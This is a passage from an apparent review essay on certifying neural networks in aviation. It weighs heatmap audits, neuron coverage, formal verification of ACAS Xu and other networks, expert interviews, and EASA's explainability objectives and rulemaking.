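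Suppose a heatmap method suggests ten possible shortcuts in a runway detector, and two of them are real. If an engineer can check each one in a day by altering some images and rerunning the detector, two weeks of work will find two faults. That is a good result for debugging. Even if the method missed five other faults, the engineers are no worse off than without it. The heatmaps in the COVID-19 study were useful in this way, and they did not need a known error rate because the marker swap provided the evidence.

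A certifier has to draw a conclusion when the inspection finds nothing, so the rate of missed faults matters most. In the earlier grass example, a clean inspection lowered the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 2.3%. If the inspection caught 30% of shortcuts instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance only to 7.6%.

Measuring how often an inspection misses faults takes more planted faults than these studies used. By the zero-failure rule, an inspection would have to find 59 out of 59 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of faults. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues used three cues and three sets of images. Even if a method had found the cue in all nine combinations, it might still miss as many as 28% of faults at the same confidence level.

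The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones that occur in practice. Methods that could find a tag struggled with a blurred background, so a rate measured on tags would be much too optimistic for a runway detector that relied on haze. Testers have no way to take a random sample of all the faults a network might have, as they can by flying a random sample of real approaches.

The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest a partial solution. A developer could train 50 copies of a runway detector with different seeds and use stress tests to find which ones rely on a shortcut. Auditors who had not seen the results would then try to identify those copies by inspecting the inner layers of all 50. This would measure how often auditors miss faults that arose in ordinary training, which are more realistic than faults created by pasting tags onto images. The test would still cover only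 shortcuts that stress tests can reveal, although the main reason to look inside a network is to find shortcuts that stress tests can't reveal.

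## Proofs and coverage measures that use the inner layers without explaining them

A program can record which neurons respond during a test, or calculate from the parameters how large an output can become, without anyone knowing what the neurons represent. If these methods gave a certifier enough assurance, the certifier would not need an explanation of the inner layers or have to rely on black-box testing alone.

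### Counting what the tests have used

In ordinary software, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. A line that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Coverage is one of the main checks against behaviour that the requirements don't call for.

DO-178C requires more test coverage for software whose failure would be more dangerous. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision, and level A adds MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. In the first test, both conditions are true. The second test changes only the height from the first, and the third changes only the wheels from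 the first.

The simplest coverage measure, the share of code lines that tests run, is uninformative for a neural network. The network's code multiplies and adds in the same way for every input, so a single image runs every line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage.

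Researchers have tried to make the measure stricter by counting a neuron as covered only if some test raises its value above zero. This may help little. In the toy network from the first section, the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 gives the four inner neurons the values 2, 2, 8 and 2, so one test again covers all of them. Requiring each neuron to be zero at least once adds only one more test, such as x₁ = x₂ = −1. The effect of x₂ on the output reverses when x₂ is larger than x₁, and neither test checks that case.

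A tester could instead try to cover every combination of neurons that are on (above zero) and off. The toy network has 16 conceivable combinations, but only five can occur. Within each of the five, the outputs follow a single linear formula, so a few tests for each would completely determine the network's outputs. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable combinations.

Practical measures have to fall between these extremes. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) proposes four criteria modelled on MC/DC, which require tests where a change in one layer's neurons changes a neuron in the next. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the hope behind such measures, which is that higher coverage means more of the network's behaviour has been tested and fewer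 bugs remain.

That hope is reasonable for ordinary code because every line is supposed to serve a requirement, so an unused line is suspicious. A neuron that stays at zero in every test might detect something rare and important, or nothing useful, and an engineer can't tell which from the coverage figure. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), that pushing tests towards higher neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and made the inputs less natural.

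Coverage would be more informative if engineers knew what each neuron responded to. If no test had activated a neuron that responds to snow on runway markings, for example, they would know which test to add. Without that knowledge, coverage can still help a developer generate varied tests, but a certifier has little reason to accept a coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

### Proving a limit on the output

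Formal verification uses the parameters more directly. Take a network with one input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two inner neurons whose values add up to the output:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method computes the range of each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 0.5, so their sum cannot exceed 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, so the method can only return "unknown".

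The two neurons are never both above zero, so a program can split the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the first neuron is zero and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. If x is more than 0.5, the second neuron is zero and y = x − 0.5, which is also at most 0.5. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the requirement holds.

Splitting takes much more computation in a larger network, since each neuron can double the number of cases. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that needs less computation, which draws a straight line above the bent graph of each neuron. Here the first neuron never exceeds 0.5x, and the second never exceeds 0.5(1 − x). The two lines add up to 0.5 for every x, which proves the requirement without splitting. The lines give a tighter bound than separate ranges because both depend on the same x. In most networks the bound is still somewhat loose, so the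 best tools use the lines first and split only where they have to.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method sound if every property it reports as proved holds. A complete method also returns either a proof or a counterexample, rather than "unknown", if given enough time. If the limit on y were 0.4, a complete method would return an input such as x = 0, where y is 0.5.

A person who studied the two neurons might notice that y is the distance between x and 0.5. This explains the inner layer, and the limit follows from it immediately, but the program reached the same limit without such an explanation.

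### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known use of these methods is on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The task suits proof unusually well. Pagetti (2023) notes that networks are replacing look-up tables, that the system's purpose can be stated in one sentence (an intruder should not enter a protected zone around the aircraft), and that engineers set the input ranges in advance.

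In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 networks with 300 inner neurons each. Each network uses the speeds and courses of two aircraft to score five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four turns. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They wanted automatic proofs because they thought nobody could reason about large networks by hand.

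A naive program might have to split this problem into 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by treating a neuron's value before and after the cut-off at zero as two separate numbers, which can temporarily be inconsistent. It fixes the inconsistencies as it searches and splits into cases only when the fixes don't work. Many neurons don't matter to a given property. Earlier specialised tools had handled a single inner layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

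The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Verification tools have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for most questions. A counterexample also helps engineers, because it gives them an exact encounter in which the network breaks the property.

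No fleet could fly enough test approaches to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion. A proof of this kind that covers the whole operational design domain takes seconds and rules out the failure in the network's own calculation. For a system like ACAS Xu, this is strong evidence that very low failure probabilities don't require an explanation of the inner layers.

The proofs are still evidence only about the properties someone wrote down. The competition uses ten properties, six of which apply to only one network each. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a left turn where only a right turn was safe. The proofs also assume that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly.

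### Whether the tools scale

Durand and colleagues object that formal methods do not scale to networks like theirs. Huang and colleagues' survey supported this in 2018, when verification methods either worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, performed on some of the competition's problems.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
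|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Camera-based taxiing | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

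The number of parameters is no longer the main obstacle. The tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the questions about tiny vision transformers unanswered. This is partly because the organisers' contributors removed the easy questions about the transformers, but transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a cut-off at zero.

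Object detectors, such as Xwing's runway network, are still difficult to verify. The competition included one based on a design called YOLO, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 properties. To make this possible, the contributors had replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and shrunk the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Collins Aerospace supplied another network with about 1.2 million input values, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, which shows that they can find faults in a network with that many inputs, but it remains unshown whether they can prove a fault absent.

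So the objection is out of date as a general statement about large networks, though it may still hold for a full-size runway detector.

### Whether to trust a proof tool

A certifier who relies on a proof has to trust the program that produced it. Nobody knows the right answers to most of the competition's questions, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the next best tool proved 123. No one produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be valid, but ten of its answers to other questions were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

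Some contributors therefore include questions designed to expose wrong answers. One set contains planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, and even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94 answers marked as incorrect or unsupported across the main part of the competition.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output that the proof places just within a safe limit may fall outside it in the aircraft. A developer could leave a margin by proving a stricter limit than required, or use a tool that accounts for rounding.

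Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. A certifier would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tools. This would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in the main part of the competition without a recorded error. Its developers created it in about two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, so a certifier might not find anyone who could vouch for every line of its code.

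### Properties that nobody can write down

The harder problem is specifying what to prove. To prove that a network reports the runway whenever one is visible, a verification tool needs a formula that determines which of all possible images contain a runway. Vidot and colleagues doubt that text or even a model could define every way a runway might look in different weather and light, through imperfect sensors. They say this is why developers use millions of images instead.

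Most proofs about image networks therefore establish a narrower property, local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the proofs for VGG16, the part of the input allowed to change ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Local robustness rules out the sudden changes of output between nearly identical images that Gariel and colleagues warned about.

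But the proof covers only images close to the chosen photograph. A shadow across the runway or a layer of snow changes many pixels by much more than these proofs allow. Local robustness also does not show that the network uses the right evidence. A runway detector that relied on the grass beside the tarmac could be robust around every test image that contained grass, and the proofs would succeed without revealing the fault.

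Some researchers get round the missing formula by using a second network to generate the images. In the taxiing problem in the table, the controller normally steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers put an image generator in front of it, so the combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that vary the surroundings. A tool can then prove limits on the steering for whole ranges of positions, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 questions.

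These proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover snow if it never generates any. Engineers then have to show by testing that the generated images resemble real ones closely enough. The argument still has an unproved part, but it now concerns the generator instead of the controller.

Formulas are much easier to write when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed the table's networks for estimating how long an aircraft part will last. The company asked whether the estimate stays within an expected range for given sensor readings and always moves in the right direction as certain readings change. α,β-CROWN and six other tools answered all 62 questions. A certifier could reasonably ask for proofs about a network like this but accept tests for a runway detector.

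### When understanding shortens a proof

The program bounded y without using the fact that y was a distance, but in a larger network such knowledge might save a lot of work. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list and tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

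The most obvious proof is to run the network on every list of four numbers from 0 to 63 and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but there are about 16.8 million such lists, and each number added to the list multiplies the total by 64. Another proof starts from a description of what the network does, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can check the attention and the copying separately, allowing for the worst case in each. This takes far fewer calculations, but the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower than the exact accuracy.

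Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main difficulty was that the networks deviated slightly from the procedure attributed to them. These small errors followed no pattern, so a proof had to assume that they might add up in the worst possible way.

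*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later used proofs to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the explanations in two earlier papers. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for fewer than half of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input.

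This is a much stricter test than asking whether a heatmap looks convincing, because a wrong explanation normally leads to a weak guarantee or none. If an applicant offered an inner-layer explanation with such a proof, the certifier could rely on the proof without judging the explanation's plausibility.

So far, though, the method works only on very small networks with tasks that have a known right answer for every input. For networks of that size, trying every input gives a better guarantee, and for the collision-avoidance networks, automatic tools provide guarantees without any explanation of the inner layers. The results therefore support the claim that understanding a network is useful for proof, but not that it is necessary. Understanding could become necessary if engineers want guarantees about networks that the automatic tools can't handle.

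For a runway detector, explanation might help more with writing the property than with proving it. If engineers established that certain neurons respond to runway edges, they could, for example, require the detector to report a runway whenever those neurons are strongly active in a suitable arrangement. A tool could then try to prove that the later layers meet this requirement. Engineers would still need to test whether the neurons respond to every real runway edge, in snow as well as over grass.

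## What certification and explainability experts say in interviews

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI or certification and asked them directly whether explanation is a tool for debugging a model or for certifying it. The experts were from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. The semi-structured interviews followed a set of main questions but left room for other points. Two people then coded the answers by theme.

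The experts thought explanation methods could help engineers find biases and other faults in a model. But *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber's later summary of the interviews, says these methods cannot fully establish whether a model is safe to use. The experts held two views on what role this leaves for explanation in certification.

### The two camps

Some experts expected explanations to contribute little to certification, arguing that it already has performance thresholds and that explanation methods are not robust enough to rely on. The others, often people who had used the methods successfully, wanted explanations as one small piece of evidence among several. Even on this view, explanations are not necessary, because a developer can often replace a small piece of evidence with more evidence of another kind.

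The argument from thresholds works only in industries that have them. In an earlier study that Fresz, Brajovic and Huber summarise, staff at German companies in car making, finance and food manufacturing often asked for clearly defined performance thresholds. A food manufacturer may have no agreed figure for its network comparable to the FAA's limit for a major failure, which an aircraft developer can look up.

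Some of the second camp's successes don't apply to certification either. The experts had found explanations especially useful for communicating with other experts, but the methods had not worked when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex. That is a serious limitation, because engineers often choose a neural network when they can't write those relationships down.

Nearly all the experts thought that explainability cannot truly be measured. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues had already listed deciding when an explanation is acceptable and finding metrics for how much confidence to place in it as open challenges. This is a problem for the second camp, because anyone who counts explanation as a small piece of evidence should be able to say how small. Certifiers accept development records without measuring how much they reduce failures, so the lack of a number does not rule explanation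 out. But an auditor who can confirm that a design review took place still cannot tell whether a heatmap is right by looking at it.

Researchers can measure how often an explanation method reveals planted faults, and Gross and colleagues measured how strong a guarantee an explanation supports. So the experts' view is too strong if it means that nothing about an explanation can be measured, though there may never be a single score for how well people understand a network. The interviews also took place before Dreyer and colleagues' automatic labelling of neurons and the neuron studies of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what experts would think of those methods.

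The experts also wanted clearer guidance on when to use each method. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) tried to extract such guidance from four safety publications that apply to self-driving cars, sorting each demand for explanatory evidence by development stage and by how firm it was. The publications describe required outcomes but don't prescribe methods, so Priyadershi had to interpret what counted as achieving those outcomes. An applicant and a certifier could easily interpret the same clause differently.

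### Evidence that may be incorrect

Certifiers check whether evidence meets a standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct, but a generated explanation may be incorrect. Interviewees raised this point less often, though it may matter more than the disagreement between the camps.

The assumption is usually reasonable for a load test on a metal bracket. The certifier checks that the laboratory applied the required load, used calibrated instruments and recorded the result. If anyone doubts the result, another laboratory can repeat the test. A laboratory might falsify its report, but a properly run test rarely gives a false result.

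An explanation method can run exactly as designed and still misrepresent the network. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced nearly the same heatmaps for a trained network as for one with random parameters. A certifier could confirm that the applicant had used the right software on the right images and find nothing wrong. Repeating the procedure would produce the same heatmap, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either.

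An applicant could deal with this by submitting an experiment that might have proved the explanation wrong, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swap of the markers on two chest X-rays. A certifier could assess the swap like any other test result, without relying on the heatmap that suggested it. To test an account of the inner layers, the applicant would alter the neurons it describes.

### When one test no longer stands for many

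Another less common point was that AI breaks an assumption engineers make when they test ordinary software, which is that one test can stand for a whole class of similar inputs. Suppose ordinary software should sound a warning below 500 feet. A tester who tries 300 feet can assume the result also holds for 200 and 400 feet, because the code treats all three the same way. The tester then needs only a few more cases, mostly around 500 feet. An AI's output, however, can change suddenly between nearly identical images, as Gariel and colleagues warned.

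This is a bigger problem for hand-picked tests than for random ones. The 30,000 clean approaches that the zero-failure rule requires count as evidence because they are a random sample of real use, so the calculation doesn't depend on one snowy approach representing all the others. But a certifier can no longer choose a few dozen representative cases and treat the rest as covered.

A proof of local robustness restores the assumption only for images very close to the tested one. The experts named formal verification among the most promising methods for certification. They also named systems designed to make decisions transparently, such as neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

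An explanation of the inner layers could, in principle, help certification by justifying much wider classes of equivalent test conditions, so that each test covers more of them. If engineers had established that a detector used only the runway's edges and ignored the surrounding ground, a test over grass could also stand for one over sand. But they would need an explanation complete enough to rule out any influence from the ground, and nobody can yet give one for such a network.

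### Aviation engineers

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, combined an analysis of aviation standards with interviews of six people: a military avionics engineer, a certification specialist, a system safety practitioner, a project manager, an academic researcher and a machine-learning engineer. They consistently described explainability as a foundation for confidence and regulatory acceptance. This sounds much more favourable than the German-speaking experts' view.

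The two results are compatible, since certification could need better explanations than anyone can yet supply. The aviation interviewees described what certification needs, while the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues judged what existing methods can provide. The aviation study also calls explanation tools immature and disconnected from the tools that aerospace engineers trust.

The five interview topics were regulation, assurance over a system's life, evidence, practical barriers and the future. None of the topics distinguished explaining a single output from explaining the inner layers, or debugging from certification. An interviewee who expects EASA to demand explanations might call them essential for regulatory acceptance without thinking they make an aircraft safer.

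The interviewees asked for other evidence too, including traceable datasets, transparent training records and tests under real operating conditions. One insisted on representative real-world data, "not just simulated", which is a fair criticism of any failure probability estimated only in a flight simulator. Several of their proposals would also suit Durand and colleagues, such as starting with less critical applications and with models that stop learning before they enter service. Some said that project leads avoid AI and use conventional logic to get through certification.

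### Medical regulators

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what regulators want. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, brought together regulators, healthcare professionals and data scientists for four workshops. The data scientists presented three models that predicted heart attacks from 22 facts about each patient, using synthetic records for 10,000 people.

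The regulators considered explanations of a whole model crucial, especially rankings of the inputs by how much they influenced its predictions. They wanted to compare these rankings with medical knowledge before approving a model. They showed little interest in explanations of a model's decisions about individual patients, and cared mainly about whether doctors could use them safely.

| Model | AUC | Three most influential inputs |
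|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | Angina, atrial fibrillation, rheumatoid arthritis |
| Random forest | 0.96 | Age, angina, weight |
| Neural network | 0.80 | Angina, age, atrial fibrillation |

The regulators saw the differences between the rankings as a reason to assess several models before choosing one. They also preferred simpler models when performance was similar. The neural network had the lowest AUC of the three models, so the workshops did not test how much performance the regulators would give up for simplicity.

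This gives better evidence than the aviation interviews do that some regulators want development explainability, but it does not show that they need an account of the inner layers. The ranking for the neural network came from permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. This only requires running the model on test data, not looking inside it.

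Permutation importance works well here because each input is a named fact, such as age. Shuffling one pixel's values across runway images would reveal very little. To get a similar ranking for a runway detector, a regulator would need someone to alter recognisable features in the images, such as grass or shadows, or to find neurons that respond to them.

In a separate pilot study, eight doctors each assessed ten patients and then saw the network's answer, its confidence and an explanation. The doctors' majority diagnosis initially differed from the network's for six patients, and changed to match it for five of them. Their overall accuracy improved, but they also abandoned a correct diagnosis of high risk because the network had wrongly rated the patient as low-risk. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Since the doctors saw the answer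 and the explanation together, the study can't show which one changed their minds.

### How much small samples can show

Small samples are good for collecting arguments. If a fifth of all experts would raise a certain point, researchers who interviewed 15 of them at random would have a 96% chance of hearing it at least once, and those who interviewed six would have a 74% chance. A single expert was enough to raise the warning about incorrect evidence, and its strength depends on the reasoning behind it.

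These samples are too small to show how common an opinion is. If eight of 15 randomly chosen experts favoured one view, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 79%. Even if all six experts in a random sample agreed, the share of all such experts who agree could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule.

None of these samples was random, which adds an error that nobody can calculate. Fresz and colleagues recruited through professional networks, as did the aviation researchers, and people in such networks may have worked on the same projects and read the same papers. The MHRA's expert group had 18 members, including all six of the paper's authors.

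People who work on explanation methods have a reason to want certifiers to use them, so their doubts are stronger evidence than their enthusiasm. The second camp's favourable experience is harder to interpret, because people who had no success with the methods may have stopped using them.

### What certification bodies ask applicants to do

Certification bodies also show their views in the audit schemes they write. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with academic partners since 2019. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the catalogue's main requirement as a statistical test. The applicant sets a minimum performance level in advance, and the model must exceed it on independent data sampled from the intended use.

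The interviewed experts use explanation to look for a model's failures rather than to increase trust in its predictions. They do so because they know of no method that can establish that a model uses the correct features, while current methods may reveal incorrect ones, such as a watermark. They agree with sceptics about what explanation can prove, but still give it a place in the audit.

Schweighofer and colleagues also argue that performance tests are not enough. They want auditors to examine the design choices, data collection, training and deployment, partly to confirm that the tests are valid. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber similarly expect certification to rely mainly on analysing how developers built a system. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, medical regulators already infer reliability mainly from performance tests and development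 documents, without understanding a model's internal logic, which makes approval decisions more uncertain.

A second scheme, developed with the certification body CertX, gives explanation a more formal role. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues derived its objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. One objective requires applicants to identify and document methods that meet the system's stated explainability needs. These methods can apply to the model, its outputs or both, so a developer might comply without explaining any inner layers.

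Forster and colleagues accept that assessors will have to judge some results qualitatively, particularly those about explainability. They also note that researchers developed the available explanation software largely separately from certification, so it is unclear whether the software is suitable for showing compliance.

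## What aviation authorities ask for and what they have approved

In Europe, an applicant has to satisfy EASA, which set out nine objectives for development explainability in its March 2024 concept paper. The FAA instead agrees with each applicant on the evidence it will accept. For now, both authorities are keeping neural networks away from the most dangerous functions.

### Who needs the explanation

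EASA says that engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, among others, need deep insight into an AI system. It expects them to want more detail about the design than the safety assessment and learning assurance provide. It also concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough.

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much authority people hand over to them. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system works with one, and a level 3 system acts with little or no human involvement. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. EASA expects applicants to need development explainability at all three AI levels, and how much they need depends mainly on the system's criticality.

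The need for operational explainability depends instead on the user's role. EASA sees no need for new explanations when a system, such as a display that highlights nearby aircraft, only improves the pilot's perception. Pilots need more explanation when they act on the system's advice or share tasks with it. A fully autonomous aircraft has no user who needs explanations, so only development explainability remains. The dispute over inner layers will therefore matter more as aircraft become more autonomous.

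EASA considers learning assurance a prerequisite for explanation, because explaining a model is impractical without confidence in how it performs. An applicant therefore can't make up for poor test results with a convincing account of the inner layers. Whether EASA also requires such an account depends on the wording of its objectives.

### The nine objectives

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Does it need an inner-layer explanation? |
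|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people, other than users, who need explanations | No, a list is enough |
| EXP-02 | State what each group needs explained | Possibly, depending on the need |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Only if output-level explanations fall short |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output | No, a confidence estimate is enough |
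| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | No, this is monitoring |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the performance limits | No, this is monitoring |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its limits | No, this is monitoring |
| EXP-08 | Include the monitoring results in the recorded data | No, this is data recording |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | No, inputs and outputs are enough |

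Six of the nine objectives concern confidence, monitoring or recording. The health monitor in the Xwing design already checks the network's confidence and whether the runway's corners form a plausible shape. Durand and colleagues could therefore partly meet EXP-04, EXP-06 and EXP-07 without examining the network's inner layers. EASA does require explainability, but much of what it means by the word has little to do with those layers.

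The recording objective serves three groups. Airlines need data to monitor safety in daily use, developers need it to notice when conditions drift from those they designed for, and investigators need it after an accident. For investigators, EASA wants crash-resistant memory that keeps its contents for a long time without power. The recording must let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs.

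EASA does not ask for a record of each neuron's output. If the model is frozen and the recording contains the complete inputs, investigators can recover those outputs by running the inputs through an identical copy. For a runway detector, the recording would need to include the camera images as well as the detected corners. EXP-09 therefore lets investigators examine the inner layers later, without requiring anyone to understand them before approval.

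EXP-02 is the most relevant to the dispute because it sets out what an explanation is for. EASA lists three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the trained model, and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. Engineers can pursue the first two without looking inside the network, as researchers did with the chest X-rays.

Unintended behaviour is harder to rule out. Inspecting the inner layers may reveal some of it, but to show that none remains, an applicant would have to account for the whole network, and nobody can yet do that for a network like the runway detector. Tests cannot fully rule it out either.

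EXP-03 lets applicants use explanation methods "at AI/ML item and/or output level", where item level means explaining the model itself. The "and/or" allows an applicant to rely on output-level explanations alone if they meet the needs stated under EXP-02. EASA takes its examples of methods from a joint project with Daedalean. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) set out to survey such methods and identify any gaps in learning assurance that they could fill.

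EASA's output-level examples include saliency maps. In experiments by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, heatmaps of this kind marked a planted tag whether or not the network used it. An applicant could therefore submit a type of evidence that EASA mentions and still learn almost nothing about the bias EASA wants to detect. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects to add objectives as research progresses. It could usefully ask applicants for each method's measured detection and false-alarm rates.

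Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, say that technical explanation under EASA's guidance serves both debugging and assurance. An applicant might meet the guidance by choosing a more interpretable design or by applying explanation methods to an opaque one. If full insight into the model's logic may not be achievable, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, so a missing explanation does not automatically prevent approval.

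### Where EASA goes beyond black-box testing

Some of EASA's learning assurance requirements are stricter than its explainability objectives. For example, applicants must give quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to assess it. The zero-failure rule is a simple example of such reasoning. EASA also wants evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including under rare combinations of conditions.

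*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical tests alone cannot satisfy these objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish that a network is correct for every possible input. The reason is true, but an applicant who has to meet a failure probability doesn't have to show that the network is always correct. The argument is stronger for robustness, where a few bad inputs between tested points could matter. Even there, the paper proposes formal verification rather than explanations of the network's inner layers.

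Applicants must also document how they collected and prepared the data, and show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer has not degraded its performance. Durand and colleagues would not require applicants to trace the training data, so here they disagree with EASA more about development records than about explanations.

### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is not law, but EASA applies the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar agreements. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed its guidance, rule proposals and research but no approved system.

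The proposed rules began with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It sets general requirements for all areas of aviation, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to the existing rules for each area.

The proposal kept several of the concept paper's limits. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. It includes explainability in the framework and discusses it in terms of operators, who must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely.

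120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, also describes a requirement for operational explainability. It reports that the specifications cover AI levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA's earlier position ruled out networks at both assurance levels A and B, so the new exclusion may be narrower. If the summary is accurate and complete, some networks whose failure would be hazardous could become eligible.

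Development explainability remains in EASA's guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to AI level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that EASA still distinguishes development explainability from operational explainability. According to the post, EASA also accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

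In its conference paper, EASA suggests questions that an authority might ask an applicant. Those under AI assurance concern the datasets, the model's performance, and whether the model generalises and is robust. Explanations are mentioned only in a question about the human role, alongside alerts, overrides and training. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that authorities, as well as users, need information about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could supply all of this information without describing any of the network's neurons.

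The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other system. These demands may conflict, because the commercial processors already in flight computers don't have to be fully understandable.

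*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA had apparently not published it by September 2026. EASA's September account of its work doesn't mention it, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency that month as still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. The task is large, since EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling, among others. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

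### When the explanation itself comes from an AI

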